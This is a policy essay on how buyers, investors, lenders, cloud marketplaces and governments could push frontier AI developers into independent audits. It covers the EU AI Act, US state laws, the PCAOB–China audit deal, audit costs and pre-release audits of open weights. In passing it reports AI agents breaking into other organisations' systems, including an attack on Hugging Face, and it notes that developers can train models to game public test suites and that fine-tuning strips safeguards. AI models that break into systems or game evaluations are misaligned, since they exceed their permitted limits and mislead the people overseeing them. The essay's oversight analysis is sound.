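Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell access to other developers' models through their cloud services. If a developer earns $1 billion a year through one of these marketplaces at a 30% margin, it has $300 million of annual profit at stake, so it would accept almost any reasonable audit to stay listed. A marketplace could apply the same audit requirement to developers in many countries, including smaller developers, and to the open-weight models it hosts.

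Amazon, Google and Microsoft do not appear to require frontier AI audits, and each has reasons not to. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. All three also make their own models. A company that delisted a popular model from its marketplace would lose customers to a competitor, and one that required audits only of its rivals would invite a complaint to competition authorities. An audit requirement would be more credible if the company applied it to its own models first. A large corporate customer could ask for that when it renews its cloud contract.

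Investors can influence even a laboratory that has no customers. Safe Superintelligence, for example, raised $2 billion in April 2025. An investor putting $500 million into such a company could release half immediately and the rest after an AAL-2 audit. Even at $3.5 million, the audit would cost 0.7% of the investment.

Investors may not want to require an audit, though, because much of the harm from an accident would fall on outsiders. A famous founder with several offers can also choose the investor who asks for the least. Pension funds have a somewhat stronger motive, because they own shares in hundreds of companies that a serious AI accident could damage.

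A lender can charge a developer a higher interest rate if it doesn't get an audit. Some companies already have loans whose rates rise slightly if they miss environmental targets. On a $10 billion loan for data centres, an extra 0.05 percentage points would cost the developer $5 million a year. In the worked example, the audit left the developer $3 million worse off before counting any extra sales, so the higher rate would change its decision. This works best for developers that borrow heavily, and those that finance their data centres from profits could ignore it.

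### How an airline audit crossed borders

Private demand has spread a safety audit around the world at least once. In 2003, the International Air Transport Association (IATA), a trade body whose members carry most of the world's air traffic, launched the IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA). Auditors use a common standard to check how an airline manages flight operations, maintenance, cabin safety and other areas. An airline that passes joins a public register and normally must renew its place every two years.

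IATA made registration a condition of membership, and by 2009 all its members were on the register. Airlines that sell seats on one another's flights also had reason to want it, since a partner's crash would hurt them too. Before IOSA, they often audited each partner separately. The US Federal Aviation Administration let American airlines use IOSA audits when checking foreign partners, and some governments have since built the audit into their oversight. More than 400 airlines are now on the register, including the largest Chinese airlines and many airlines that are not IATA members. An audit can therefore spread between countries that distrust each other when companies on both sides need the business.

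Airlines on the register have fewer accidents. For 2018, IATA reported 0.98 accidents per million flights for registered airlines and 2.16 for the others. But IATA runs the audit, and the comparison cannot separate the audit's effect from differences that existed before it. Registered airlines are more likely to be large, to fly newer aircraft and to come from countries with strong regulators. If a careful airline had one accident per million flights both before and after its audit, and a careless airline that never joined had two, the registered airline would look twice as safe even though the audit changed nothing.

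A better test would compare the change in accident rates at airlines that joined only because of IATA's deadline with the change at similar airlines outside IATA. Even that would be difficult, because accidents are so rare that one crash can sharply change a small airline's accident rate. Frontier AI has far fewer companies, so researchers there would do better to count the problems that auditors find and developers fix.

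IOSA is therefore good evidence that commercial pressure can spread an audit, but weaker evidence that the audit prevents accidents. The AI industry lacks some of the conditions that helped IOSA spread. Airlines need partners to sell tickets to places they do not fly, while a frontier developer can reach customers in most countries through its own website. The nearest equivalent to IATA's membership rule would be for the Frontier Model Forum to expel developers without an audit, but a developer would lose much less by leaving the Forum than an airline would by losing its partners.

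### When a buyer cannot insist

A buyer's threat to reject unaudited models is credible only if it has a good audited alternative. Suppose an unaudited model would save an agency $20 million a year more than the best audited one. An official who enforces the audit rule gives up a visible saving to avoid a risk that nobody can measure, and will be tempted to grant a waiver. The Pentagon faced a similar choice when it worried that CMMC was driving suppliers away. Buyers can reduce the problem by joining together, or by giving audited bidders an advantage instead of excluding the rest. A 5% advantage on a $4 million contract is worth up to $200,000, which won't cover the cost of an audit, but the combined advantage across dozens of contracts could.

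A developer can also give up a sale rather than accept an audit. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* describes the US government's "very public breakup with Anthropic", which followed a dispute over the limits that Anthropic wanted to place on military use of its models. The company was willing to risk losing a very large customer over a condition it disliked, and another developer might do the same over an audit. Officials can also use purchasing rules to punish a company for reasons unrelated to safety, so a published standard and a right of appeal would make an audit requirement easier to trust. California's order reflects some of that distrust by telling the state's security chief to review federal decisions that label a supplier a risk, according to *California's AI Executive Order Establishes New Trust and Safety Procurement Standards* (2026).

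Public buyers must also follow trade rules, mainly the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement, whose parties include the United States, the EU, the UK, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. For contracts the agreement covers, a government may not treat suppliers from other parties worse than its own. It may set only those conditions for bidding that are essential to confirm that a supplier can do the job, and its technical requirements must not create unnecessary obstacles to trade. The agreement allows exceptions for national security and for measures necessary to protect public safety or human life.

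An audit requirement can comply with these rules if it relates to the purchase and applies equally to every bidder. A clause that accepts only auditors based in the buyer's own country would be harder to defend, since a foreign developer might have to pay for a second audit while local rivals need only one. It would be safer for the buyer to publish its criteria for auditors and accept any auditor, domestic or foreign, that meets them. China applied to join the agreement in 2007 but has not joined, so the agreement leaves other governments free to exclude Chinese suppliers.

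Rules that favour domestic suppliers also weaken foreign developers' incentive to get audited. GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), defined "American AI Systems" as those developed and produced in the United States. If an agency buys only such systems, a French or South Korean developer can't win the contract however good its audit is, so the agency's audit requirement gives that developer no reason to get one.

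## Reaching developers based in other countries

A government can't send auditors into a laboratory in another country unless that country agrees, but it can deny the developer customers, capital, chips or something else the developer wants until the developer has had an audit. A requirement that a developer must meet to sell or operate in a place, wherever the developer is based, is usually called a market-access condition.

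The AAL-2 audit in the earlier example cost $3.5 million. At a 30% profit margin, a foreign developer would need about $12 million of annual sales in a country to justify having the audit just to stay there. A developer with $5 million of sales would do better to leave.

### Where a government has a hold

| What the developer wants | Who controls it | What refusing an audit could cost | How the developer can avoid the condition |
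|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to put a model on the market | The market's regulator | All sales there | Exclude the country in the licence, or publish the weights and let people download them |
| A local representative, where the law requires one | The regulator and the representative | The right to sell | Ignore the duty, or hire a firm that asks few questions |
| A local subsidiary | Local courts and regulators | Fines, seized assets, orders against managers | Close the office and sell online or through a reseller |
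| App stores and payments | Apple, Google and payment companies, often at a government's request | New mobile users and paying subscribers | Send users to a website or another payment service |
| A stock listing | The exchange and the securities regulator | Access to capital and part of the share price | List elsewhere or stay private |
| Advanced chips | The exporting government, chiefly the United States | Slower training | Buy smuggled, older or domestic chips |
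| Cloud computing | The cloud company and its government | Slower training and fewer customers served | Rent through an intermediary in a third country |

Italy and South Korea used some of these measures against DeepSeek in early 2025, over privacy. When Italy's data protection authority asked what the company did with Italians' data, DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing the data, and the app disappeared from the Italian app stores. South Korea had more success. DeepSeek appointed a local representative and admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law, and its app left the Korean stores on 15 February. The company then changed its privacy policy, and the app returned on 28 April. However, changing a privacy policy is much easier than admitting an auditor, and Koreans could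 still use DeepSeek's website while the app was unavailable.

Chips offer more leverage over developers that depend on American supplies. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department allowed G42 in the United Arab Emirates to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, on condition that it met security and reporting requirements. If each chip cost $40,000, the purchase would be worth $1.4 billion, and a $3.5 million audit would add 0.25% to the cost. The department could make an audit another condition of such licences. It has much less leverage in China, where it already restricts the best chips. To gain more, it would have to offer to sell more chips there, which would also help Chinese developers train more capable models.

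### How far the EU's rules reach

The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, a company can be fined just for refusing a request for information.

Article 54 of the EU AI Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires developers based outside the EU to appoint a representative there before placing a model on the market. The representative must verify that the developer has prepared the required technical documents and met its other duties, keep the documents for ten years, and answer the AI Office's questions. A representative with reason to think the developer is breaking the rules must resign and tell the AI Office why. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk.

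A representative is a poor substitute for an auditor, because the developer chooses it and Article 54 does not mention testing the model. But the duty to resign could give the AI Office an early warning about a developer it knows little about. The representative would lose a client by resigning, so the AI Office should ask each representative what it checked.

The Act's territorial rules leave two gaps. A laboratory that uses its models only internally, outside the EU, has placed nothing on the EU market. A developer can also exclude Europe. The Chinese company Tencent, for example, has released several models under licences that do not apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, if a developer clearly rules out use in the EU and another company builds the model into a product for Europeans anyway, the second company takes on the developer's duties.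 That company may have no training records to show an auditor.

The European Commission says it prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and use its powers when these fail. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after those powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) puts the number of recipients at more than 30. Some of them had stayed away from the voluntary talks, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). The Commission does not appear to have published the full list, so outsiders can't tell how many Chinese developers are on it.

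The best-known cases involve American companies. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU AI Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into other organisations' systems over the summer. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the Office had found the documents that the companies volunteered insufficient, and it asked about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that lawyers dispute whether the EU AI Act covers these incidents. One difficulty may be that OpenAI's agents were inside a test environment, while the Act's duties depend on a model being on the market.

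Both companies have a large European business to protect, so their cases are weak evidence of what would happen with a developer that has no office, assets or paying customers in the EU. The AI Office also has few people to pursue such a developer. Its evaluation unit has roughly one person for each company that received a request, based on the staff figure in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 staff for supervising these models by 2030.

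The Commission can sometimes use another law, the Digital Services Act. In January 2026 it opened an investigation of X under that act over sexually explicit images made with X's Grok tool, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The act covers online platforms, so it wouldn't help with a company that only publishes model weights.

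### How far the American state laws reach

California defines a frontier developer by what the company has trained and does not mention where it is based. New York's law, as the legislature first passed it in 2025, applied to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. Davis Wright Tremaine expects developers to offer advanced models nationwide, including in California, New York and Illinois, which would make the three states' laws work together as a national standard. A foreign developer that sells to Americans could therefore have to follow these laws too, and from 2028 the Illinois law would require it to hire an auditor if it met the thresholds.

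A state court can generally hear a case against a foreign company only if the company has deliberately done business there. Selling subscriptions to people in Chicago would probably be enough, but posting model weights on a website that anyone can visit might not be.

US states can set conditions on products sold within their borders, even if they are made elsewhere. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although almost all the farms were in other states. Courts are more wary of state laws that interfere with foreign trade, because foreign policy belongs to the federal government. A state attorney general who won a $1 million penalty against a company with no assets in the United States would also have trouble collecting it.

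No state appears to have enforced its frontier AI law against a developer based abroad. California is still working out some of the basics of putting its law into practice, including which companies such policies should cover (Ziosi, 2026, *Trust but Verify*).

### How the United States got into China's audit files

For nearly 20 years, American officials tried to inspect the Chinese accounting firms that audit companies listed in New York. Congress had created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after scandals at Enron and WorldCom, to inspect the auditors of companies on American exchanges. The PCAOB now inspects firms in more than 50 jurisdictions.

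China kept out inspectors from the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). In 2009 China's securities regulator restricted access to audit documents on national security grounds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022). The two sides signed a memorandum in 2013 and began a pilot inspection in 2016, but the PCAOB found the access inadequate and the talks stalled.

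Congress then passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. The House approved it on 2 December 2020 (Congressional Record's *Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* (2020)), and it became law on 18 December (Walsh, Eldridge and Son's *Market Trends 2024 25 Disclosure on the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* (2025)). The Act required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to ban trading in a company's shares if a foreign government prevented the PCAOB from inspecting the company's auditor for three years in a row. The first bans would have come in 2024.

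The PCAOB declared in 2021 that China was blocking its inspections of audit firms. In March 2022 the SEC began naming the companies at risk of a US trading ban, and it named more than 135 that year, according to Akin Gump's *Navigating the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act*. About 200 Chinese companies, worth a total of $1.3 trillion, traded in the United States at the time.

On 26 August 2022, the two sides signed an agreement, which they did not publish and described differently. The American side described direct access to staff and complete freedom to choose which audits to inspect. The Chinese side described joint planning, said its own officials would hand over the documents and take part in interviews, and required the Americans to work from Hong Kong. Inspectors could read unredacted papers containing sensitive material under "view only" procedures.

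The PCAOB tested whether China would honour the agreement. Its fact sheet, PCAOB (2022), lists three requirements: the PCAOB had to be able to choose the firms and audits on its own, see complete audit papers and keep what it needed, and question anyone involved. More than 30 of its staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong inspecting eight audits by two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong. They deliberately chose types of audit that China had previously refused to show them, including those of large state-owned companies. They also required documents to be sent by two deadlines to see whether the Chinese authorities would meet them. On 15 December the PCAOB announced that it had complete access and withdrew its 2021 finding.

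Inspectors found serious deficiencies in all four of the KPMG Huazhen audits and three of the four from PwC Hong Kong. These deficiencies meant that the auditor had not collected enough evidence to support its opinion, but not necessarily that the company's accounts were wrong. The PCAOB said the results resembled those of first inspections in other countries. Still, the findings suggest that investors had relied for years on audits that were weaker than they looked.

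### What has happened since

Congress shortened the deadline from three years to two at the end of 2022. The PCAOB then inspected firms that together audit 99% of US-listed Chinese companies by market value. Its acting chair said in a September 2025 speech that inspectors had reported critical findings at every Chinese and Hong Kong firm they had examined (PCAOB, *Financial Statement Auditors*). The PCAOB has also barred some small Hong Kong firms, including one that had worked on Luckin Coffee's accounts (Bloomberg Tax, *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day*, 2025) and another in July 2026 (Ho, *PCAOB issues first enforcement order since January*).

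Some Chinese companies may be avoiding the PCAOB's inspections of Chinese auditors by using auditors outside China. About 70 companies based in mainland China went public in the United States between January and September 2025, and most of them used auditors from other countries. The PCAOB can inspect those auditors too, but a small audit firm in another country may find it hard to check a factory in Henan.

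In February 2026, the SEC's chair said new PCAOB members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement (Roland, 2026, *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*). The agreement has nevertheless survived. In October, the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in mainland China (China Economic Review, 2026, *US top auditor visits China for inspections*). He watched an inspection in Shanghai, so the inspectors no longer work only from Hong Kong. It was the first such visit by a head of the PCAOB (Caixin, 2026, *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩*).

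### Why the threat worked

The Congressional Research Service thought the Act had probably prompted the deal. The timing supports this, since the deal came 20 months after the Act, whereas talks without a threat had failed for well over a decade.

A trading ban would have been expensive for China. If it had cut the value of those companies by only 10%, their owners would have lost $130 billion, and no other stock market could easily have replaced the American one. The threat of a ban was also believable, because the law gave officials a deadline and little room to back down. The companies had good reason to want a deal, since their government was the obstacle. And the United States was asking for something that dozens of other countries already allowed.

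China's concession was also limited. Inspectors examined the accountants' work, not the companies themselves. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. With some of its most sensitive companies leaving, China could offer access more comfortably.

A threat like this becomes less effective as the target prepares for it. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *The Appropriate Legal Process for the Potential Delisting of Chinese Companies* (2025) reports that the value of US-listed Chinese companies had fallen from $2.1 trillion to $1.09 trillion by March 2025. Chinese companies raised $2 billion through new American listings in 2024, down from $14 billion in 2021. China's crackdown on its technology companies explains part of the decline, but a second threat of delisting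 would still put less money at risk than the first did.

### Whether it would work for AI

| What helped with financial audits | The position in frontier AI |
|---|---|
| Many Chinese companies needed American investors | Alibaba and Baidu trade in New York. Z.ai and MiniMax chose Hong Kong, and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had no listing at the start of 2026 |
| The PCAOB had standards and trained inspectors | There is no agreed audit standard, and specialists are scarce |
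| The ban was automatic and had a date | No American or European law bans a foreign model for lacking an independent audit |
| The United States already inspected its own audit firms | Only Illinois requires frontier audits, starting in 2028 |
| Inspectors wanted to see accountants' papers | Auditors would want access to models that both governments treat as strategic assets |
| A banned share was hard to trade | Anyone can copy a model once its weights are public |

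On this evidence, an American threat to delist unaudited developers would probably fail for now. It would put pressure on Alibaba, which also has a full listing in Hong Kong, but it would not apply to most other leading Chinese developers.

Access to foreign customers may matter more to some developers. In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax earned more than 70% of its $53 million revenue outside mainland China. At a 30% margin, that foreign revenue would yield at least $11 million in profit, about three times the cost of the audit. But no single country accounts for all of that revenue, so several would have to ask for the same audit.

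Chinese developers may not want American visitors. In July 2026, a delegation from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, failed to get meetings with some leading Chinese technology companies. *The Uninvited Inspectors* (王, 2026), a piece from the state-run China Economic Net, points out that the commission had called for tighter export controls and more sanctions. A technical auditor with no such history, or one from a third country, might get a better reception.

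Two features of the 2022 agreement would work well for AI audits. Auditors could read model internals, which developers fear losing, without taking them away. There could also be a trial period, in which a regulator chooses two Chinese developers without consulting anyone, asks for particular test records by a set date, and then decides whether the access was good enough to rely on.

### What China already checks

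China has its own market-access condition for generative AI. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. By March 2025, companies had done so for 346 services. The rules also let the regulator have foreign services blocked if they don't comply.

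A 2024 technical standard, since replaced by a similar national standard, describes the assessment. It lists 31 risks, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination and infringement of privacy. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The company also writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The company can run the tests itself or hire someone else. Officials then review the results and ask the model their own questions.

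Chinese officials check a developer's claims, which no American authority routinely does before a release. But their tests mostly cover what a chatbot tells the public. A model could refuse 95% of forbidden political questions and still write working cyberattacks. Z.ai has offered a public chatbot under this system since 2023, yet it released the poorly safeguarded GLM-5.3.

Other Chinese measures come closer to the subject of a frontier audit.

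| Measure | Is anyone independent of the developer involved? | Does it cover catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Filing and security assessment | Yes, officials review and test the service | Barely |
| Safety commitments that 17 companies, including DeepSeek, made through an industry alliance in December 2024 | Not in any binding way | Partly, through promises on safety testing and frontier research |
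| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, official guidance from September 2025 | No, it is advice | Yes, including loss of control and help with weapons |
| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, from Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI, July 2025 | Yes, when the laboratory tests other developers' models | Yes, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and deception |
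| Tests by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, part of the industry ministry's system | Independent of the companies, but not of the state | Partly |

Shanghai AI Laboratory is one of several state-linked bodies that could supply frontier auditors. In 2025 it applied its framework to Chinese and American models and reported that none had crossed its "red lines", the levels of risk it considers unacceptable. So far it has only evaluated other developers' models, not fully audited them. It also builds its own models, so it would be auditing competitors.

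China may add to its rules. Its economic planning agency said on 3 November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. Those standards could cover training and internal use, which the present filing rules mostly leave out. They would support an audit only if someone other than the developer had to check compliance and the tests included the dangers in the last column of the table. China's government could require both far more easily than any foreign regulator could, because every Chinese developer needs its permission to operate.

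### South Korea's rules and its chips

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, also applies to foreign developers. Foreign companies above certain size thresholds, such as a million daily users in Korea, must appoint a local representative. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations must assess and reduce risks over the model's lifetime and report the results to the science ministry. The Act doesn't require an independent audit, and its maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. The government also promised at least a year without fines.

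The safety duties will probably apply to foreign developers first. SK Telecom's A.X K1, a domestic model, uses 33 billion parameters per token and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens. By the earlier formula, its training took roughly 2 × 10^24 operations, a fiftieth of the threshold.

The government has much more influence over Korean developers through computing power. In August 2025 it chose five teams to build national models and gave them access to publicly funded chips. It drops teams after periodic reviews, and in January 2026 it dropped two, including Naver's. The ministry could make an AAL-1 audit part of a later review and pay the auditor's fee out of the project's budget. A team that depends on those chips would be unlikely to refuse. Auditing Korean teams would also give South Korea a better answer if an American company complained that foreign developers faced stricter requirements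 than Korean ones.

### The risk of retaliation and divided markets

Governments do retaliate over technology rules. In December 2025, the office of the US Trade Representative threatened European companies with fees and restrictions if the EU kept acting against American technology companies. It named Mistral, France's leading AI developer, among them. China also has financial holdings it could use in a dispute. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation warned that mass delistings could provoke Chinese investors to sell American securities. They held $370 billion in shares and $1.3 trillion in bonds.

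An audit requirement can also be a cover for protectionism. A country that wants to favour its own developers could demand an audit from a local firm that knows those developers' systems well, schedule foreign companies last and describe this as a safety measure. An auditor who must report to a hostile government could also learn where a model is weak. A foreign developer would then have good reasons to refuse an audit other than hiding a danger.

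Developers sometimes respond to a country's rules by leaving. Meta withheld some of its Llama models from Europe, and Tencent's licences exclude three markets. Small countries are hurt most. Suppose a developer earns $1.5 million a year in a country and leaves to avoid a $3.5 million audit. The country's residents lose the model, but a cyberattack or an epidemic that someone causes with it elsewhere can still reach them, and the developer otherwise carries on as before. A small country acting alone therefore loses access to the model and gains very little safety.

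A developer with $1 billion of sales in a market the size of the EU or the United States would accept an audit to keep them. Much of the audit's benefit would extend to the developer's users everywhere, because it has one set of weights to guard and usually one process for deciding on releases. Ten small countries could have a similar effect by asking for the same audit. If each accounted for $5 million of sales, the developer would risk losing $15 million of profit on $50 million of sales by refusing a single audit that costs $3.5 million.

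A government should design the condition carefully because other countries may retaliate, but that risk is a weak reason to have no condition. The American demand on China's audit firms survived partly because the United States made the same demand of its own firms. A government that wants to require audits of foreign developers should first require them of domestic ones and, as with purchasing rules, accept any auditor that meets published criteria. It should also give a year's notice, which would be enough time for a developer to find an auditor and for the developer's government to decide what the auditor may see. The three years allowed by the 2020 Act would be too long for frontier AI.

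## Reaching small developers and open-weight models

A year's notice helps a developer find an auditor but doesn't help it pay for one. A start-up may want an audit that would use up half its safety budget. When a developer releases a model's weights publicly, a later audit can't undo the release.

### What audits and evaluations cost

Frontier AI audits have no public price list. The closest thing is the estimates by Brundage and colleagues, which the table below includes. Other published figures cover only part of the work, or similar work in other fields.

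The best-documented cost figure comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and used AI models to go through about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI provided about $400,000 in free credits, which covered this computing but no salaries, and METR charged no fee. The investigation covered seven questions about one incident and left out OpenAI's plans for preventing another. A small developer would rarely need an investigation this expensive, because this one had to cover material produced by about 1,200 agents.

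Ordinary testing is cheaper, at least when each test is run only once. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one academic project spent about $40,000 testing nine models on nine sets of tasks for AI agents. Running each test eight times would cost about $320,000. Repetition matters because an agent's results vary from run to run. On one customer-service test, an agent succeeded 60% of the time in a single run, but 25% of the time when it had to succeed in all eight runs.

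Financial auditing offers a comparison based on actual fees. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires larger listed companies in the United States to pay an auditor to examine their financial controls but exempts smaller ones. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) found that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year a company lost its exemption.

| Cost | What it pays for | What it leaves out |
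|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | Nine models on nine sets of agent tasks, once each | Repeat runs; any check of the company |
| $320,000 | The same tests, eight times each | Any check of the company |
| $400,000 | Model credits for METR's investigation | Salaries; everything outside one incident |
| $219,000 | The extra fee for an audit of financial controls | The company's own staff and software |
| $300,000–600,000 | An AAL-1 audit (estimate) | The developer's staff time and any delay |
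| $1 million or more | An AAL-2 audit (estimate) | The developer's staff time and any delay |

### How one fee weighs on three firms

Suppose an audit costs every developer $500,000, and each developer spends 5% of its revenue on safety.

| Annual revenue | Fee as a share of revenue | Fee as a share of the safety budget |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 2.5% | 50% |
| $500 million | 0.1% | 2% |
| $10 billion | 0.005% | 0.1% |

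The smallest firm could pay for the audit only by giving up a lot of other safety work, which might do more good.

As a share of revenue, real audit fees differ less between small and large companies than the table's do, because a small company gives an auditor less to examine. Fox News reported GAO figures from 2006, when listed companies worth up to $75 million paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees per $100 of revenue. Companies worth more than $1 billion paid 13 cents, which makes the difference ninefold, compared with 500-fold in the table. The difference for frontier AI audits is probably between the two. A small developer has fewer staff to interview and fewer records to read, but testing a model for dangerous abilities costs about the same whoever made it.

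### Ways to lower the burden

**Scaling the audit to the risk** is the most obvious remedy, and the assurance levels already do it to some extent. Sarbanes-Oxley exempts companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares. Since 2020 it has also exempted many companies above that threshold with under $100 million in revenue, which helps biotechnology firms that spend years developing a drug. The exemptions may make accounts less accurate. From 2014 to 2016, according to official figures in the GAO report, 4% of exempt "emerging growth" companies had to make a material correction to their accounts each year, compared with 1.5% of the largest audited companies. But the rate for other exempt companies was 2.5%, slightly below the 2.7% for medium-sized audited ones, so the emerging growth companies' inexperience may explain more of their higher rate than the missing audit does.

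An auditor can also reuse results from a similar model, as the EU's code of practice allows. A start-up that adapts an audited open-weight model could rely on the original report and pay only for tests of what it changed. But a small change can have a large effect. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning a model on harmless data can weaken its refusals, so the auditor should at least repeat the safeguard tests.

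Shared test suites save each developer from designing its own. AISI gives away its testing software, Inspect, and the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers, maintains a common format for publishing results. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi et al., 2024) suggests that auditors develop their methods on open models and then use them on closed ones. For simple question-and-answer tests, researchers have cut the computing needed by a factor of 100 or more and still ranked models in nearly the same order. For tests of agents, the reduction is at best about 3.5-fold.

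But cheap tests can miss dangerous abilities. AISI has found that tests with a fixed computing budget can understate what a model can do. Developers can also train their models to do well on a public suite, so the auditor should keep some questions private.

**Pooled or subsidised fees** shift the cost to those who can afford it. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, charges small medical device makers about a quarter of its standard fee for many reviews. Stein and colleagues recommend paying for AI auditors with a mix of public money and industry fees. If the three firms in the table shared the $1.5 million cost of their audits in proportion to revenue, the smallest would pay about $2,900, the middle one $71,000 and the largest $1.43 million. The largest firm would supply 95% of the money and might expect a say in how strict the audits are, so someone else should run the fund.

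Government institutes can test a model free of charge. AISI and its American counterpart have tested DeepSeek's models, for example. Stein and colleagues want public bodies to run the most safety-critical model tests and leave most checks of governance and security to private firms. They estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public staff. However, a free model test is not an audit of the company, and an institute with few staff will probably test the leading developers' models first.

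Finally, a law can give developers a **grace period** after they cross a threshold. Illinois allows 90 days, as Clark Hill notes, while Sarbanes-Oxley gives emerging growth companies up to five years. Some companies use the time to prepare. GAO found that audit fees rose by a median of $80,000 in the year before a company lost its exemption, partly because some companies paid for a practice run. But in five years, a developer with four releases a year could put out 20 models without an audit. Ninety days is much more sensible for frontier AI, though the grace period should not apply to releasing a powerful model's weights.

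### Whether audits entrench the largest firms

An audit duty could protect large companies from competition, because they can absorb a fixed cost that smaller rivals can't. Large companies may even welcome the duty. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. OpenAI may simply prefer one clear standard, so its endorsement doesn't show that it wanted to hurt competitors, but the law will cost it very little.

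Critics of Sarbanes-Oxley make the same argument. According to Ho, Ann Wagner, who chairs the congressional subcommittee on capital markets, said in June 2025 that the audit of financial controls can cost a small company over $1 million a year and may discourage companies from going public. In 2006, researchers at the RAND Corporation linked the law's costs to a rise in small listed companies going private. But GAO found it unclear whether later exemptions for young companies had increased new listings.

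Supporters of audit duties reply that thresholds and subsidies solve the problem. I expect they are mostly right about the state laws.

 

The $500,000 audit in the table would cost a developer with $500 million in revenue 0.1% of that revenue. Training a frontier language model can cost $50 million to $100 million, so computing costs keep out far more start-ups than the audit would.

Legal thresholds don't bind private buyers, though. A bank may demand the same audit from a 30-person start-up as from Google, although it could accept a shorter review or a government test from small suppliers instead. Subsidies usually cover the auditor's fee but not the cost of meeting the standard. A free audit is little help to a company with 30 staff if the standard requires a 20-person internal safety team. Entrenchment would become a serious problem if legislators extended the duty to much smaller firms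 or required AAL-2 audits of everyone.

### Why open weights need an audit before release

If an auditor finds that a closed model can help someone make a pathogen, the developer can fix or withdraw the model the same day. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a safer version, and everyone who downloaded the old one can keep using it.

Users of an open-weight model can retrain it for a harmful purpose, undo its safety training or delete protective code, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They may also use it to look for weaknesses in similar closed models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at best make the process expensive.

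A yearly audit, like the one in Illinois, therefore works poorly for open-weight models. If a developer releases weights in February and the auditor arrives in September, the auditor may find a danger in weights that have been spreading for seven months. A law could instead require the auditor's report before the developer releases the weights.

Developers sometimes launch a model before releasing its weights, and an audit can take place in between. Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and released its weights in November. A few weeks is just about enough for a short AAL-1 audit, especially if the auditor starts before the launch. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends a tiered approach, in which developers release weights only when a model meets concrete, testable safety criteria.

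An auditor who monitors a developer after it releases a model's weights learns little about how people use the model. The developer can see what customers do on its own service, but not what happens on other companies' computers. If 90% of use takes place elsewhere, even perfect records from the developer would cover only 10% of use. Later audits are still useful for checking how the developer handles its next model.

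### What the auditor should test

Prompting the finished model shows only the minimum an attacker could get out of it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls for auditors to have full access to the weights and internal states, and to test the model after deliberately fine-tuning it for harm. Full access is less of a concern here than in other audits because the developer is about to publish the weights anyway.

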